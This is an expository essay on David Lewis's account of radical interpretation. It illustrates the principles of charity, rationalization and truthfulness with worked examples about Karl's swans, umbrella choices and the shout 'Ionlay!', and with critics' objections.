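The difference can be large. Suppose a strict teacher taught Karl to distrust generalizations from a handful of cases, so he gave "all swans are white" a prior of 1/10 instead of 1/2. After 20 white swans, his degree of belief is 0.7. An interpreter who puts herself in Karl's place but considers only his evidence will ascribe 0.95 to him. If she also considers his schooling, she will ascribe 0.7, which seems better.

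This does not mean she should borrow everything. If Karl's place included his temperament, his habits of thought and the present state of his brain, then in his place she would be Karl and would believe whatever he believes. That is true, but it doesn't help her find out what he believes. Improved charity needs a definition of his place that includes what has happened to him but not how he responds to it. Training is hard to classify because it happened to him and also changed how he responds.

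Lewis tells the interpreter to ascribe the errors that "we would have made, or should have made", but these can differ. Suppose Karl watches a roulette wheel come up red eight times in a row. Many people in his position would think that black was due, although they should not, because earlier spins don't affect later ones. If the interpreter knows she is one of these people, she has to decide whether to ascribe to Karl the opinion she would have had or the one she should have had. Grandy's principle favors the first, because, as Siantonas notes, it allows the interpreter to ascribe unreasonable beliefs as readily as false ones. Siantonas reads Lewis the other way, as holding that Karl's beliefs are those it is rational to hold given what he has perceived. This reading fits Lewis's opening statement that Karl should believe what he ought to, and it makes Lewis's rule stricter than Grandy's.

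Lewis's interpreter starts with the light that reached Karl's eyes, but the swan calculation starts with 20 white swans, so the interpreter must first work out from the light what Karl saw. Critics whom Elliott discusses, including Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, argue that this is circular because what people see can depend on what they expect to see. If Karl takes it for granted that swans are white, he may see a grey swan as white on a foggy morning. The interpreter then has to know Karl's beliefs to identify his evidence, but needs that evidence to work out his beliefs.

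Elliott answers that Lewis defines experiences and beliefs together, as the detective's story defined X, Y and Z, and never meant to settle Karl's experiences first. A state counts as the experience of seeing something white partly because white things usually cause it and partly because it usually leads to beliefs about something white. This removes the circle, but it means that the interpreter also has to work out Karl's evidence and can't start with a list of it.

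### Why only "approximately"

Lewis uses the word "approximately" in every part of his rule and says that it is important, because the rule leaves out the effects of training. Everyone knows that upbringing affects how people reason and what they like, but common sense has no exact account of how. If it did, Lewis would add that account to the rule. Instead, he asks the interpreter not to apply the rule too strictly.

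In the case of the strict teacher, the formula gives 0.95 and Karl's actual degree of belief is 0.7, so "approximately" has to cover a gap of 0.25. Lewis sets no limit on the gap. A large allowance would admit a Karl who gives the claim about swans even odds, while a small one would exclude people with unusual schooling. It might be better to let the allowance depend on the case, so that an interpreter who learns that Karl had a strict teacher expects a larger gap in a particular direction. Common sense is enough for that, though not for putting a number on the gap.

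Lewis later saw that a particular belief of a person's could depart from the rule altogether. In his 1983 postscripts, he compares people with calculators. In the Texas Instruments 58C, a mass-produced model, a certain hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17. If a defective 58C is in that state, but the state no longer has its usual effects there, Lewis says that the number is still in register 17 because of the role the state plays in calculators of that model generally. In the same way, Karl might believe that he is a fool even if the best interpretation of him on his own would not include that belief. He would only have to be in the state that, in human beings generally, is the belief that one is a fool.

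This makes charity apply mainly to Karl's kind rather than to Karl himself. The scheme that assigns beliefs to physical states has to make people mostly reasonable on the whole, and Karl has whatever beliefs it assigns to his states. Exceptions like the foolish Karl must be rare, because if they were common, the state would not be that belief in anyone.

### Whose opinion counts

Lewis anticipates the complaint that the interpreter's view of what Karl ought to believe is only her opinion. He replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

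This is hard to fault as advice to an interpreter. A teacher marking a pupil's sums has to rely on her own arithmetic, and relying on arithmetic she thinks is wrong would be no improvement. But Lewis set out to explain what makes it true that Karl believes one thing and not another, and the joke does not settle that question. Suppose two interpreters have both seen black swans, but one would have started with a prior of 1/2 in "all swans are white" and the other with 1/10. When they apply improved charity to Karl, who has seen 20 swans, the first ascribes to him a degree of belief of 0.95 and the second 0.7. If each is right by her own standard and there is no other standard, Karl's degree of belief depends on who is interpreting him. That would conflict with Lewis's presupposition that the physical facts about Karl settle what he believes, so far as anything does.

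Lewis can avoid this result if the interpreter's opinion is only her estimate of what Karl ought to believe. The teacher likewise uses her own arithmetic as a guide to the right answer, and she can be mistaken. Siantonas states Lewis's principle this way, without reference to the interpreter's own method, and finds support in the more objective tone of Lewis's later work. On this reading, at most one of the two interpreters is right about Karl, though the standards of reason may be too loose for either 0.95 or 0.7 to be uniquely correct.

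Lewis's general answer is that the standards come from folk psychology. Elliott quotes a 1993 letter in which Lewis describes folk psychology as first distinguishing more from less rational behaviour and then predicting "a certain modicum of rationality". The standards would therefore belong to a theory that everyone shares, and an interpreter with odd ideas about evidence could get them wrong. But it is doubtful whether the shared theory is detailed enough to determine how readily people should generalize about birds.

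### The contrived method

As Lewis states it, the rule requires some common method. He places no explicit limit on what the method may be, so taken literally, the rule requires almost nothing.

Suppose an interpreter wants to ascribe to Karl the belief that the moon is a swan's egg. She needs a single method that leads from her evidence to her beliefs and from his evidence to this one. She can use this: "Given a life history exactly like mine, believe what I believe. Given a history exactly like Karl's, believe that the moon is a swan's egg. Given any other history, believe what you like." This counts as an inductive method because it takes a life history and returns a system of beliefs. Since her history will always differ from Karl's in some detail, she can construct a similar method for any beliefs she wants to ascribe to him. The bare rule forbids only ascribing very different beliefs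 to two people with exactly the same evidence.

Requiring the method to work by conditionalization does not help. The interpreter can build a prior that is half her own present beliefs and half the beliefs she wants to ascribe to Karl. Her half assigns probability 1 to her having had her history, and Karl's half assigns probability 1 to his having had his. Since nobody can have had both histories, conditionalizing on either one eliminates the other half. She therefore keeps her own beliefs, and Karl ends up with the ones she wanted to ascribe to him.

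The swan example has the same problem, without any trickery. The interpreter has seen a black swan, so her degree of belief that all swans are white is now 0, whatever prior below 1 she started with. Her present belief is therefore compatible with almost any prior, while Karl's depends heavily on his prior. If the shared method gives "all swans are white" a prior of x, Karl's degree of belief after seeing 20 white swans is 21x ÷ (20x + 1).

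| Prior for "all swans are white" | Karl, after 20 white swans | The interpreter, after a black swan |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2080 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0 |

The answer of 0.95 came from the prior of 1/2, and nothing in the interpreter's opinion of swans supports that prior over the others. Her opinions about ravens and sheep may help a little. If she generalizes readily about them, a method that required a lot of evidence before generalizing about swans would look peculiar. But this counts only against methods that treat swans and sheep differently for no reason, and the bare rule allows those methods.

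A case from the philosopher Robert Williams, which Siantonas retells, shows how far ordinary good behaviour can go along with an absurd interpretation. Lucy is in Leeds and has recently been to York, where she looked at a house she wants to buy. On the usual interpretation she believes that the house is still standing there. On another, which Williams calls Paranoid, she believes that there is nothing at all beyond what she can currently perceive or affect, and she doesn't mind. She does expect a house to be there next Tuesday when she arrives, and she signs the contract because she wants to sleep in its bedroom that night. (Williams allows for telephones and the internet by moving Lucy back a few centuries.)

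Paranoid Lucy's beliefs are consistent, she revises them properly as she travels, and she acts sensibly on them. No observation could count against her view, because by the time she observes anything, it is within her reach. The Paranoid interpretation is still obviously wrong, and Williams concludes that an interpreter must expect more of people than consistency and a sensible choice of means. Some beliefs are unreasonable in themselves. In terms of Lewis's rule, Lucy's evidence and her way of learning from it are fine, but her prior is wrong to favour a void.

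The rule should therefore require a reasonable common method, one that a sensible person could use, and likewise a reasonable system of basic values. Lewis very likely intended this. In 1974 he already tells the interpreter to go by "our notions of reason" when she decides which beliefs to hold back, and Elliott quotes a passage from 1980 in which he speaks of a person's "reasonable initial credence function", that is, a reasonable set of priors. (His later "principles of humanity", which are not Grandy's principle, make the restriction explicit and add a ban on contrived contents.)

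In the same passage Lewis adds a test that the 1974 rule lacks. A set of priors belongs to Karl only if it would also have fitted how he was disposed to act had his experience been different. This makes contrivance harder, because the method that led Karl to the swan's egg covered only his actual life and would now also have to cover the one in which the fourth swan was black. But someone patient enough could extend the list of special instructions to those other lives, and Paranoid Lucy passes the test without any list. The requirement that the method be reasonable is still needed to exclude such cases.

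That demand resolves the moon example and lets us ascribe to Lucy a belief in York, but it doesn't fix Karl's exact degree of belief that all swans are white. If sensible people might give that claim a prior anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, improved charity puts his degree of belief somewhere between 0.70 and 0.99. He thinks the claim is likely, but the interpreter will have to look at how he is prepared to act on it to find out how likely he thinks it is.

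## Rationalization: ascribing reasons for what the agent does

Rationalization starts from what Karl does, whereas improved charity starts from what has happened to him. Lewis requires an interpreter to ascribe beliefs and desires to Karl that give him good reasons for his behaviour. If his arm goes up at noon, these beliefs and desires should make it a good thing, from his point of view, for his arm to go up then.

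The reasons need not be good from anyone else's point of view. Suppose Karl spoons salt into his coffee. He may want it sweet and think the salt is sugar, in which case his action makes sense given his belief, even though salt won't sweeten the coffee. Or he may know that it is salt and like his coffee salty. Both interpretations give him a reason, so the interpreter needs charity to choose between them. If someone had filled the sugar bowl with salt, charity would favor the first interpretation, because the interpreter would have made the same mistake in Karl's place.

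Lewis states the principle in terms of decision theory. The interpreter lists the ways Karl could behave at a given moment, so that he must do exactly one of them. The one he does should have the highest expected utility, or tie for the highest, according to the beliefs and desires she ascribes to him. Those beliefs and desires must also be coherent enough for her to compare the expected utilities.

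### Movements and actions

Lewis uses "behaviour" to mean raw behaviour, which is bodily movement described without mentioning what the person intends. It includes the path of Karl's fingers as he signs a cheque, but not the act of signing. Lewis allows that the interpreter could apply the principle to actions instead. She would then have to work out what Karl was doing and why at the same time, since the same movements might be paying the plumber or testing a new pen.

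Raw behaviour is difficult to describe. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis considers a player who kicks a ball to a teammate. This description is "mentally loaded", because it assumes a good deal about what the player wanted and believed. Recording the angle of the knee and the speed of the foot would avoid the assumption, but ordinary people don't know such figures, so the figures can't be part of folk psychology. They would also apply only to creatures with bodies like ours.

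Lewis's solution is to describe the movement by what it would have done in suitable surroundings. The player's body moved in such a way that, with a ball at his feet and a teammate some distance away, the ball would have gone to the teammate. People would recognize this description as correct if they heard it, and it could be equally true of a mindless machine thrashing about in free fall. Lewis only wants to show that the mental assumptions in an ordinary description can be removed, and he doesn't recommend talking this way.

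Some movements have no reasons behind them. When Karl trips on the doorstep, his arms fly up, and an interpreter should not look for a desire that this movement serves. In a 1983 passage that Elliott quotes, Lewis says that beliefs and desires that make raising a hand worthwhile typically cause an intention to raise it, and that this intention typically causes the hand to go up. Karl's arms fly up without any such intention.

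### Why Karl carries an umbrella

Suppose that carrying an umbrella costs Karl 1 unit of utility, whatever the weather, and keeps him completely dry. (This is simpler than the earlier umbrella case, where the cost depended on the weather.) Carrying it is then the better act whenever:

degree of belief in rain × loss from getting wet > 1

The interpreter sees Karl leave the house with his umbrella. Perhaps his degree of belief in rain is 0.2 and getting wet would be a loss of 10 for him, which gives an expected loss of 2 if he leaves the umbrella behind. But a degree of belief of 0.05 and a loss of 40 also give 2. On this second interpretation, Karl thinks rain is unlikely but dreads getting wet. He might also give rain a chance of one in a thousand and regard getting wet as a catastrophe, with a loss of 2,000. His behaviour fits all three interpretations equally well.

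Suppose that at breakfast Karl heard a forecast of a 20 per cent chance of rain, and that he has no reason to distrust it. The interpreter would have had a degree of belief of 0.2 in his place, so by improved charity she should ascribe 0.2 to him, which rules out 0.05. With that degree of belief he would take the umbrella if getting wet were a loss of anything more than 5, so she can't conclude that the loss is exactly 10. The part of charity that concerns values narrows the range a little, since people seldom mind getting wet as much as breaking a leg.

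In this example the interpreter uses charity to settle the belief, then infers something about the desire from behaviour. Lewis thought it was a mistake always to work in this order. When he tries to adapt Davidson's method to his own problem, the interpreter works out Karl's beliefs from charity and from the sentences Karl holds true, and only then uses Karl's behaviour to find out what Karl wants. Lewis complains that this neglects the evidence that behaviour provides about belief.

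A bet can show it. Suppose Karl is staying in all day, so that he won't get wet whatever happens, and a friend offers him ten bars of chocolate if it rains, for a price of one bar. Suppose too that each bar is worth the same to him, in wet weather or dry. If his degree of belief in rain is 0.2, he can expect two bars for the price of one, and he should accept. If it is 0.05, he can expect half a bar and should decline. His answer is evidence of what he believes about the weather, however much or little he minds getting wet. (Decision theorists have proved "representation theorems", on which a rich enough pattern of choices fixes all of a person's probabilities and utilities, but as Elliott points out, they typically rely on unrealistic conditions.)

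### What Karl would have done

A single act provides very little evidence of an agent's reasons. Karl may have taken his umbrella because he has a bad knee and wants something to lean on, whatever the weather. The interpreter can test this by asking what he would have done if the forecast had been different. The table compares four interpretations, each of which explains why he took the umbrella when the forecast was a 20 per cent chance of rain.

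| Interpretation of Karl | Forecast of 2% | Forecast of 5% | Forecast of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| He trusts forecasts, and getting wet would cost him 10 | leaves it | leaves it | takes it |
| He trusts forecasts, and getting wet would cost him 40 | leaves it | takes it | takes it |
| He thinks the real chance is a quarter of the forecast, and getting wet would cost him 40 | leaves it | leaves it | takes it |
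| He wants a walking stick | takes it | takes it | takes it |

If Karl would have left the umbrella at home on a forecast of 5 per cent, he was not using it as a walking stick, and he is not someone who trusts forecasts and would lose 40 by getting wet. But we cannot tell from his choice on any forecast whether he trusts forecasts and would lose 10 or discounts them and would lose 40. In the second case he thinks rain is a quarter as likely but would lose four times as much by getting wet, so his expected loss from leaving the umbrella at home is the same.

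An interpreter could tell them apart by using the bet on chocolate or the principle of charity. People don't usually divide forecasts by four, and she should not suppose that Karl does unless something in his life has given him a reason to. If he grew up with a local forecaster who predicted rain four times as often as it came, dividing by four would be sensible, and she should ascribe that habit to him.

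Elliott notes that the 1974 principle mentions only what Karl does, not what he would have done. This has encouraged readers to treat Charity and Rationalization as independent. Anandi Hattiangadi imagines them as voters. Ms Charity ranks interpretations by how well they fit the evidence Karl has received, Ms Rationalization by how well they fit his behaviour, and a third voter only by how natural the contents of his attitudes are. The correct interpretation is the best compromise between the three rankings. Elliott objects that none of the voters considers what Karl would have done if the forecast had been 5 per cent. Their compromise therefore can't depend on it, even though it is what shows whether he took the umbrella because of the weather.

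Elliott's example is a fear of clowns. Karl may be disposed to run away at the sight of a red nose and silly shoes. If he never sees a clown, he still has the fear, but even a complete record of his movements would contain no evidence of it. This is no problem for Lewis's imaginary interpreter, because the physical facts she starts with include what would have happened in other circumstances. An ordinary observer would have to guess, or show Karl a clown and see how he reacts.

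The test that Lewis added in 1980, of how Karl would have acted on different experience, is part of a fuller statement, which Elliott quotes. A reasonable set of priors and a reasonable system of basic values both belong to Karl if:

- he is disposed to act more or less as the two of them together make rational, once he has conditionalized on all his evidence;
- he would have been disposed to act in this way if his experience had been different;
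- no other such pair fits his dispositions more closely.

The 1983 version puts the central idea in symbols. Let P be Karl's priors and U his basic values. P and U fit Karl if, for every course of evidence e he might receive, what he would do after e maximizes expected utility, calculated from U and from P conditionalized on e. The table applies this test to three possible forecasts. Karl's trust in forecasts is part of P, because P specifies how likely rain is given each forecast he might hear.

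The interpreter can also use evidence from Karl's other days. The scheme in Lewis's postscripts, which assigns attitudes to physical states, has to work for Karl at different times as well as for other people. She can't ascribe a horror of rain to Karl on Monday but not on Tuesday if the relevant state of his brain has stayed the same.

What a person chooses when he has fewer options doesn't always reveal what he prefers, though economists have often treated it that way. Elliott gives the example of Karl, who is cycling along a two-lane path when he sees another cyclist coming towards him in his lane. He would most like to change lanes. Failing that, he would rather carry on and let the other cyclist go round him than stop. To test the second preference, suppose he finds that he can't change lanes. He may well conclude that the other cyclist can't either, and stop. This doesn't show that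 he preferred stopping all along, because he also learned something about the path when he lost the option. So an interpreter who wants to know what Karl would do with fewer options must also ask what he would learn from losing them.

### What Karl could have done instead

Rationalization compares what Karl does with the alternatives, so the result depends on which alternatives are included. In 1974 Lewis required only that the set be "suitable". In 1981 he proposed that a person's options are the most specific things that person can make true at will.

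Schwarz, in *What are our options?*, objects that Lewis's definition can't be right, because some facts are beyond anyone's control. Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon, so by raising his hand Karl makes it true that he raises his hand and Caesar crossed the Rubicon. This conjunction is more specific than the proposition that Karl raises his hand, so the definition implies that simply raising his hand is not one of Karl's options.

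A better definition of an option is hard to find. Schwarz (2020) argues in *Objects of Choice* that a description of an option should contain nothing the agent is unsure of, but that the descriptions must be detailed enough to tell all the available acts apart. These demands often conflict. When Karl pours a glass of wine, he can pour a little more or a little less. These are different acts, but he has no idea how many millilitres either involves. Describing his options as raw behaviour makes the conflict worse, because he has no opinion about the exact movements of his wrist. "Takes it" and "leaves it" are detailed enough to explain why someone takes an umbrella, but the conflict is more serious for a definition of belief and desire meant to cover every act.

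Karl may also be wrong about what he can do. Suppose the umbrella hangs on a high hook that he could reach but thinks he can't, and he goes out without it. An interpreter who lists taking the umbrella among his options may conclude that he doesn't mind getting wet. To avoid this, she has to know what he believes he can do, but she was relying on Rationalization to find out what he believes. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that Lewis's account is circular for this reason. Elliott replies, as he did about Karl's evidence, that the interpreter can treat the options as another unknown instead of settling them first. She can then look for the combination of options, beliefs and desires that best fits Karl's evidence and behaviour.

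Elliott reports a more extreme case from Robert Williams, who invented Paranoid Lucy. An "option-fatalist" is always certain that there is exactly one thing she can do, and it is always the thing she does. Because her act is the only option she believes she has, it has the highest expected utility, so she is rational whatever she does and whatever she wants. If Karl walks into a storm without his umbrella, an interpreter could say that he hates getting wet, knows that it is pouring, and believes that he can do nothing else. Asking what Karl would have done on other evidence doesn't exclude this interpretation, because the interpreter can say that he would have believed that act was his only option too.

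Elliott concedes that Rationalization alone could never exclude the option-fatalist, but he thinks the other constraints normally do. Someone who began with reasonable beliefs and learned from an ordinary life would not come to think that only one act was ever open to him. Karl, for example, has often changed his mind about taking his umbrella, which gives him reason to think he had more than one option. Elliott adds that Williams can't give this answer, because on Williams's theory the interpreter has to establish a person's options before she ascribes any beliefs to him.

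The reply seems right, but it makes Rationalization depend heavily on the requirement that Karl's beliefs be reasonable. Without that requirement, the principle would make any behaviour compatible with any desires. The reply also allows for people who are briefly fatalists. Karl may be standing at the end of a diving board, wanting very much to jump but convinced that he can't. An interpreter who assumed that jumping was one of his options would wrongly conclude that he would rather stay dry.

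## Truthfulness: from beliefs and desires to the meaning of words

Charity and Rationalization give the interpreter an account of what Karl believes and wants, stated in her own language, but she still does not know what any of his words mean. Lewis links Karl's attitudes to the meanings of his words with the principle of Truthfulness, which requires Karl's beliefs and desires to make him a party to a convention of speaking truthfully in his language. The idea of a convention comes from Lewis's book *Convention* (1969), which begins with situations that don't involve language.

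### Telephones and lanterns

People have a coordination problem when each wants to fit in with what the others do and more than one arrangement would suit them all. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, provided everyone does the same. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, repeat an example from Lewis's youth in Oberlin. When a telephone call dropped, the original caller rang back and the other waited. The reverse rule would have worked just as well, but if both had dialled at once, neither would have got through.

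Signals can solve the same kind of problem. In Longfellow's poem about Paul Revere, the sexton of a Boston church knows how the British will attack, while Revere has to prepare the defence and can see only the church tower. The sexton hangs one lantern if they are coming by land and two if by sea. The opposite code would have worked equally well. In the table, 1 means Revere prepares the right defence and 0 means he prepares the wrong one.

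| | Revere takes one lantern to mean land | Revere takes one lantern to mean sea |
|---|---|---|
| The sexton hangs one lantern for land | 1 | 0 |
| The sexton hangs one lantern for sea | 0 | 1 |

Each man does best to use the code he expects the other to use. Lepore and Stone explain that, on Lewis's view, the meaning of the lanterns is nothing more than these mutual expectations.

A convention is a regularity that people follow in a recurring coordination problem because they expect one another to follow it, although they could have settled on a different one. Ideally, they all know this about each other. Russell and Quine had pointed out that the first language can't have begun with an agreement, since the parties would have needed a language to negotiate in, but Lewis's conventions can develop without an explicit agreement. People facing a new problem do whatever occurs to them, sometimes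 succeed, and then repeat what worked, as two people in a rowing boat fall into a common rhythm.

### Truthfulness and trust

Lewis defines a language as a function that assigns truth conditions to sentences. There are infinitely many such functions, and nobody speaks most of them, so we need to explain what makes one of them Karl's language. In *Meaning Without Use*, Lewis (1992) restates his answer that a group uses a language when its members are, by convention, truthful and trusting in it. They are truthful if they avoid uttering its sentences unless those sentences are true in it, and trusting if they expect others to be truthful in it.

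In his 1969 book, Lewis mentioned only truthfulness. He added trust in *Languages and Language* (1975), and Schwarz, in *Language Use Without Trust*, wonders whether Lewis had a good reason to. Under a convention of truthfulness, everyone already expects the others to utter only true sentences, and by the 1992 definition that expectation is trust. Mentioning trust separately at least draws attention to the hearers, whom the interpreter needs when choosing between similar meanings.

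### "Ionlay!"

Lewis's example is the sentence "Ionlay!", which is Pig Latin for "lion". Suppose the interpreter proposes that it is true when a lion is present. She then has to find the following attitudes among those she has already ascribed to Karl:

1. He wants not to utter "Ionlay!" unless a lion is present.
2. He believes that his partners in conversation want the same.
3. When he hears "Ionlay!", he believes that a lion is present.
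4. He believes that his partners respond to it in the same way.
5. He believes that they expect all this of him, or at least that they don't expect anything to the contrary.
6. He believes that they expect him to have the fifth belief too, or at least don't expect the contrary, and so on.

The desire alone would not be enough. Karl might have it because of a private superstition that the word attracts lions, so that it is safe to say only when one has already arrived. If he believes that his partners share the desire and know a lion when they see one, he can learn from their shouts. If he also believes that they learn from his, he has a reason to avoid false alarms, which would send his friends up a tree needlessly.

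Expectations about expectations keep this arrangement stable. If Karl thought his friends considered him a joker, he would expect them to ignore his shouts and would have less reason to be careful about when he shouted. At these higher levels, Lewis doesn't require Karl to believe that his friends have ever considered the matter, as long as Karl doesn't think they expect something different.

The interpreter can now test other meanings. If "Ionlay!" meant that a leopard was present, Karl ought to mind shouting it when there was only a lion, but he doesn't. A vaguer meaning, such as "a lion or a leopard is present", is harder to exclude. Someone who wants not to shout unless there is a lion also wants not to shout when there is neither a lion nor a leopard. When he hears the shout and concludes that there is a lion, he also believes that there is a lion or a leopard. Every attitude on the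 list therefore fits this meaning as well.

Here we can use a measure of trust that Lewis devised for a different problem, the likelihood ratio. This is the probability that someone will utter a sentence if it is true, divided by the probability that someone will utter it if it is false. Suppose that on a typical evening a hearer assigns probability 0.1 to a lion being nearby, 0.1 to a leopard and 0.8 to neither, and that half the lions are male. He expects to hear "Ionlay!" with probability 0.9 if there is a lion and 0.01 if there isn't.

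| Proposed meaning of "Ionlay!" | Probability of the shout if true | Probability if false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lion or a leopard is present | 0.455 | 0.01 | 46 |
| A lion is present | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 |
| A male lion is present | 0.9 | 0.057 | 16 |

The hearer's trust is greatest when the sentence means that a lion is present, so this is the best of the three interpretations.

"Ionlay!" might also be an order to climb a tree. Lepore and Stone regard this as a weakness of Lewis's theory, since one lantern in the tower could equally mean "the British are coming by land" or "prepare the land defences". The problem seems less serious when hearers respond differently. If one of Karl's friends reaches for a spear, another picks up her child and a third is already in the tree and stays there, they act differently but share a belief about a lion.

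### Sentences nobody has uttered

Karl's friends often shout "Ionlay!", but almost all the sentences of any language are never used. There is no longest sentence, and hardly anyone writes one of more than a hundred words. Stephen Schiffer noticed that this is a problem for Lewis. If nobody ever utters a sentence, nobody utters it falsely, whatever it means. Two languages could therefore give the same meaning to every sentence in use and different meanings to the rest, and Karl's community would be truthful in both.

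Lewis first replied by appealing to the likelihood ratio, arguing that people think even a very improbable sentence is slightly more likely to be uttered if it is true than if it is false. By 1992 he had given up this solution. He imagines an enormous sentence of nested clauses, with references to "the aforementioned" and "condition (b*)". Anyone who heard it would suppose that the speaker was trying to win a bet, filibustering or feigning madness. They would think the sentence almost as likely to be uttered if it were false as if it were true, so the ratio would be about 1 on any interpretation.

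Lewis's eventual answer relies on the kind of simple rules that Generativity requires. The way people use sentences determines what those sentences mean. Those meanings determine the rules of the language, and the rules determine the meanings of all the other sentences. If the interpreter can translate Karl's sentences for "the lion is behind the hut" and "the hut is behind the tree", she can work out how he would say that the lion is behind the hut that is behind the tree, even if nobody has ever said it.

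Many sets of rules fit the sentences people actually use. Lewis imagines a grammar of English with one extra rule, by which any expression containing the word "cabbage" more than forty times is a sentence meaning that God is great. He calls such grammars "bent", and hopes that all the "straight" ones, the kind a linguist might propose, will agree about unused sentences if they agree about the used ones. The interpreter had the same difficulty with the inductive method by which Karl came to believe the moon was a swan's egg. Generativity, like improved charity, helps her only if she may dismiss some rules as contrived.

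The rules can also settle the meaning of sentences in daily use. In an example Lewis takes from M. J. Cresswell, everyone in a community is a devout theist, and a certain sentence might mean either that Max likes cookies or that God knows that Max likes cookies. The speakers believe that each of these is true whenever the other is, so truthfulness and trust hardly favour one meaning over the other. But the sentence contains words for "Max", "likes" and "cookies", and none for "God" or "knows", which favours the first meaning.

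### Karl's beliefs in Karl's words

Once the interpreter has worked out what Karl believes and what his sentences mean, she can use the Triangle principle to determine how he would express those beliefs himself. If he believes to degree 0.9 that a lion is present, and "Ionlay!" has the same truth condition as her sentence "A lion is present", then he also believes what "Ionlay!" expresses to degree 0.9.

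Names complicate this. In his 1983 postscripts, Lewis discusses Pierre, who has heard of a city called "Londres" and believes that it is pretty. Pierre does believe that London is pretty, but this depends partly on which city he has heard of. His mind could have been exactly the same if the city he had heard of under that name had been Bristol. Lewis wants the interpretation to record only what is in Pierre's mind, so the interpreter can't just replace "Londres" with "London".

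Manifestation connects Karl's beliefs with his speech more directly, but it doesn't apply when he has a special reason to deceive or keep a secret. Lewis thinks this principle adds nothing to the others, because if Karl wants to avoid saying false things and acts on what he wants, he will normally say what he believes. Lewis suspected there should be a similar principle for desires but could not see how to state it.

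### Room for lies

Karl can satisfy Truthfulness even if some of what he says is false or insincere, because people can belong to a convention that they sometimes break. Hunger may outweigh his wish not to shout "Ionlay!" when there is no lion, but the lie works only because his friends trust the word.

Truthfulness also doesn't rule out every kind of deception. In *What's the Good of Language?*, Berstler describes Judith, who finds her brother Quentin's cake disgusting but tells him it is the best dessert she has had all week. Her only other dessert that week was a burnt experiment, so what she says is true, but she knows Quentin will take it as a compliment. Berstler argues that Judith conforms to the convention of truthfulness while deceiving him. If she had said the cake was delicious, she would have broken the convention while benefiting from other people's respect for it. Berstler thinks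 this makes lying unfair in a way that misleading is not.

Too many lies would destroy the convention. In the example of the lions, the likelihood ratio was 90 because false alarms had a probability of only 0.01. If that probability rose to 0.3, the ratio would fall to 3, and at 0.9 a shout would carry no information. If only Karl lied habitually, he would do less damage, because the convention also depends on his usual partners. As with the defective calculator, Lewis uses the best interpretation of Karl's kind to determine what Karl's words mean.

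Some sentences keep their meaning even though hardly anyone trusts them. A market trader says "I can't go any lower" whether or not it is true, and his customers still understand him. Lewis can explain this by Generativity, because the trader's words get their meanings from other sentences in which people do rely on them. But the example fits Lepore and Stone's more general worry that the information a signal carries can differ greatly from its ordinary meaning when people have conflicting interests.

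### Three orders of work

Lewis compares three ways of using the principles together. The first starts from the sentences Karl accepts and borrows as much as possible from Davidson, who used charity to work out beliefs and meanings together. It has five steps:

1. The interpreter makes a first guess at Karl's beliefs by Charity.
2. She sets aside the occasions on which he seems to have a reason for deception or secrecy, and uses Manifestation to find out from his dispositions to speak which sentences he believes.
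3. She looks for meanings for his sentences and revises her guess about his beliefs. She balances Charity against Generativity and keeps to the Triangle principle. (This step is Davidson's own problem.)
4. She uses Rationalization to infer Karl's desires from his behaviour.
5. She checks whether her new account changes which of his utterances looked deceptive. If it does, she returns to the second step.

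Lewis objects that this method makes no use of Truthfulness, so it treats speech as a display of Karl's beliefs and neglects the social practice in which Karl has expectations about his hearers. He also objects that it leaves out what Karl's non-verbal behaviour reveals about his beliefs, such as his response to the bet on chocolate. Lewis suspects that Davidson's problem, taken by itself, may have many very different solutions, even if the full problem has more or less only one.

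The second method, which Lewis prefers, almost reverses the order. The interpreter first works out Karl's beliefs and desires, treating his speech as just one more kind of behaviour to explain. She then uses his attitudes to speaking and listening to work out what his sentences mean. Finally, she uses the Triangle principle to work out how his beliefs and desires are expressed in his own language.

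In the third method, the interpreter considers every complete interpretation and keeps whichever best satisfies all six principles. No anthropologist could work this way, but Lewis's imaginary interpreter has unlimited patience. Lewis would fall back on this method if the problem could not be divided without losing information, and he says this would be "no great defeat".

Lewis only hopes that the interpreter can settle Karl's beliefs before she understands his words. This hope is reasonable for beliefs about lions, because they affect where people run. But if Karl believes that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, this may make no difference to anything he does except talk, and most of his evidence for it came from what other people said or wrote. To explain the sounds he makes in an oral exam in history, the interpreter has to suppose that he expects the examiner to understand them in a certain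 way, so she is already working out what they mean. This is a problem for the order of Lewis's steps, but not for his claim that the principles taken together settle what Karl believes and means.

Stalnaker has a related doubt about Lewis's later work, where Lewis repeats that it would be better to start with attitudes and go on to language. Lewis still develops his theory of content for a language, because he is replying to Hilary Putnam, who had posed the problem that way. Stalnaker does not see how to restate the theory for thoughts without assuming that thoughts are structured like sentences, an assumption Lewis wanted to avoid.

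### One shout, three explanations

In Lewis's preferred order, the interpreter can't begin by assuming that Karl speaks truthfully. Suppose Karl and his friends are roasting meat by a river at dusk, and he shouts "Ionlay!" The interpreter has to explain the shout the same way she explained his reaching for the umbrella. Let p be his degree of belief that a lion is nearby.

He may be giving an honest warning. Suppose the warning has a value of 20 to him if there is a lion, and a false alarm has a value of −30, because he dislikes misleading his friends and they will listen less next time. If p is his probability that there is a lion, shouting is better than keeping quiet when 20p is greater than 30(1 − p), which means p is above 0.6.

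He may instead be trying to deceive them. The warning and the false alarm have the same values as before, but he would also gain 40 by having the meat to himself. Shouting is then worth at least 40 − 30 = 10 to him, even if he is certain that there is no lion.

Or they may be playing a hunting game, in which nobody will take the shout seriously. Playing on is worth 5 to him if there is no lion, and −20 if there is one, because then he ought to be raising a real alarm. Shouting as part of the game is worthwhile if 5(1 − p) > 20p, that is, if p < 0.2.

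| Interpretation of the shout | What it shows about p | What Karl does next | If there had been no meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest warning | above 0.6 | climbs a tree | he would still have shouted |
| Deception, with no sign of a lion | nothing | goes back for the meat | he would have kept quiet |
| Play-acting | below 0.2 | goes on with the game | he would still have shouted |

The same shout can therefore be evidence that Karl believes there is a lion, evidence that he doesn't, or no evidence either way. The interpreter has to know what he wants from shouting before she can treat it as testimony. Even an honest warning is hard to interpret without that knowledge. If Karl's loss from a false alarm were only 5, he would warn his friends whenever p was above 0.2, so he might honestly shout "Ionlay!" while thinking there was probably no lion.

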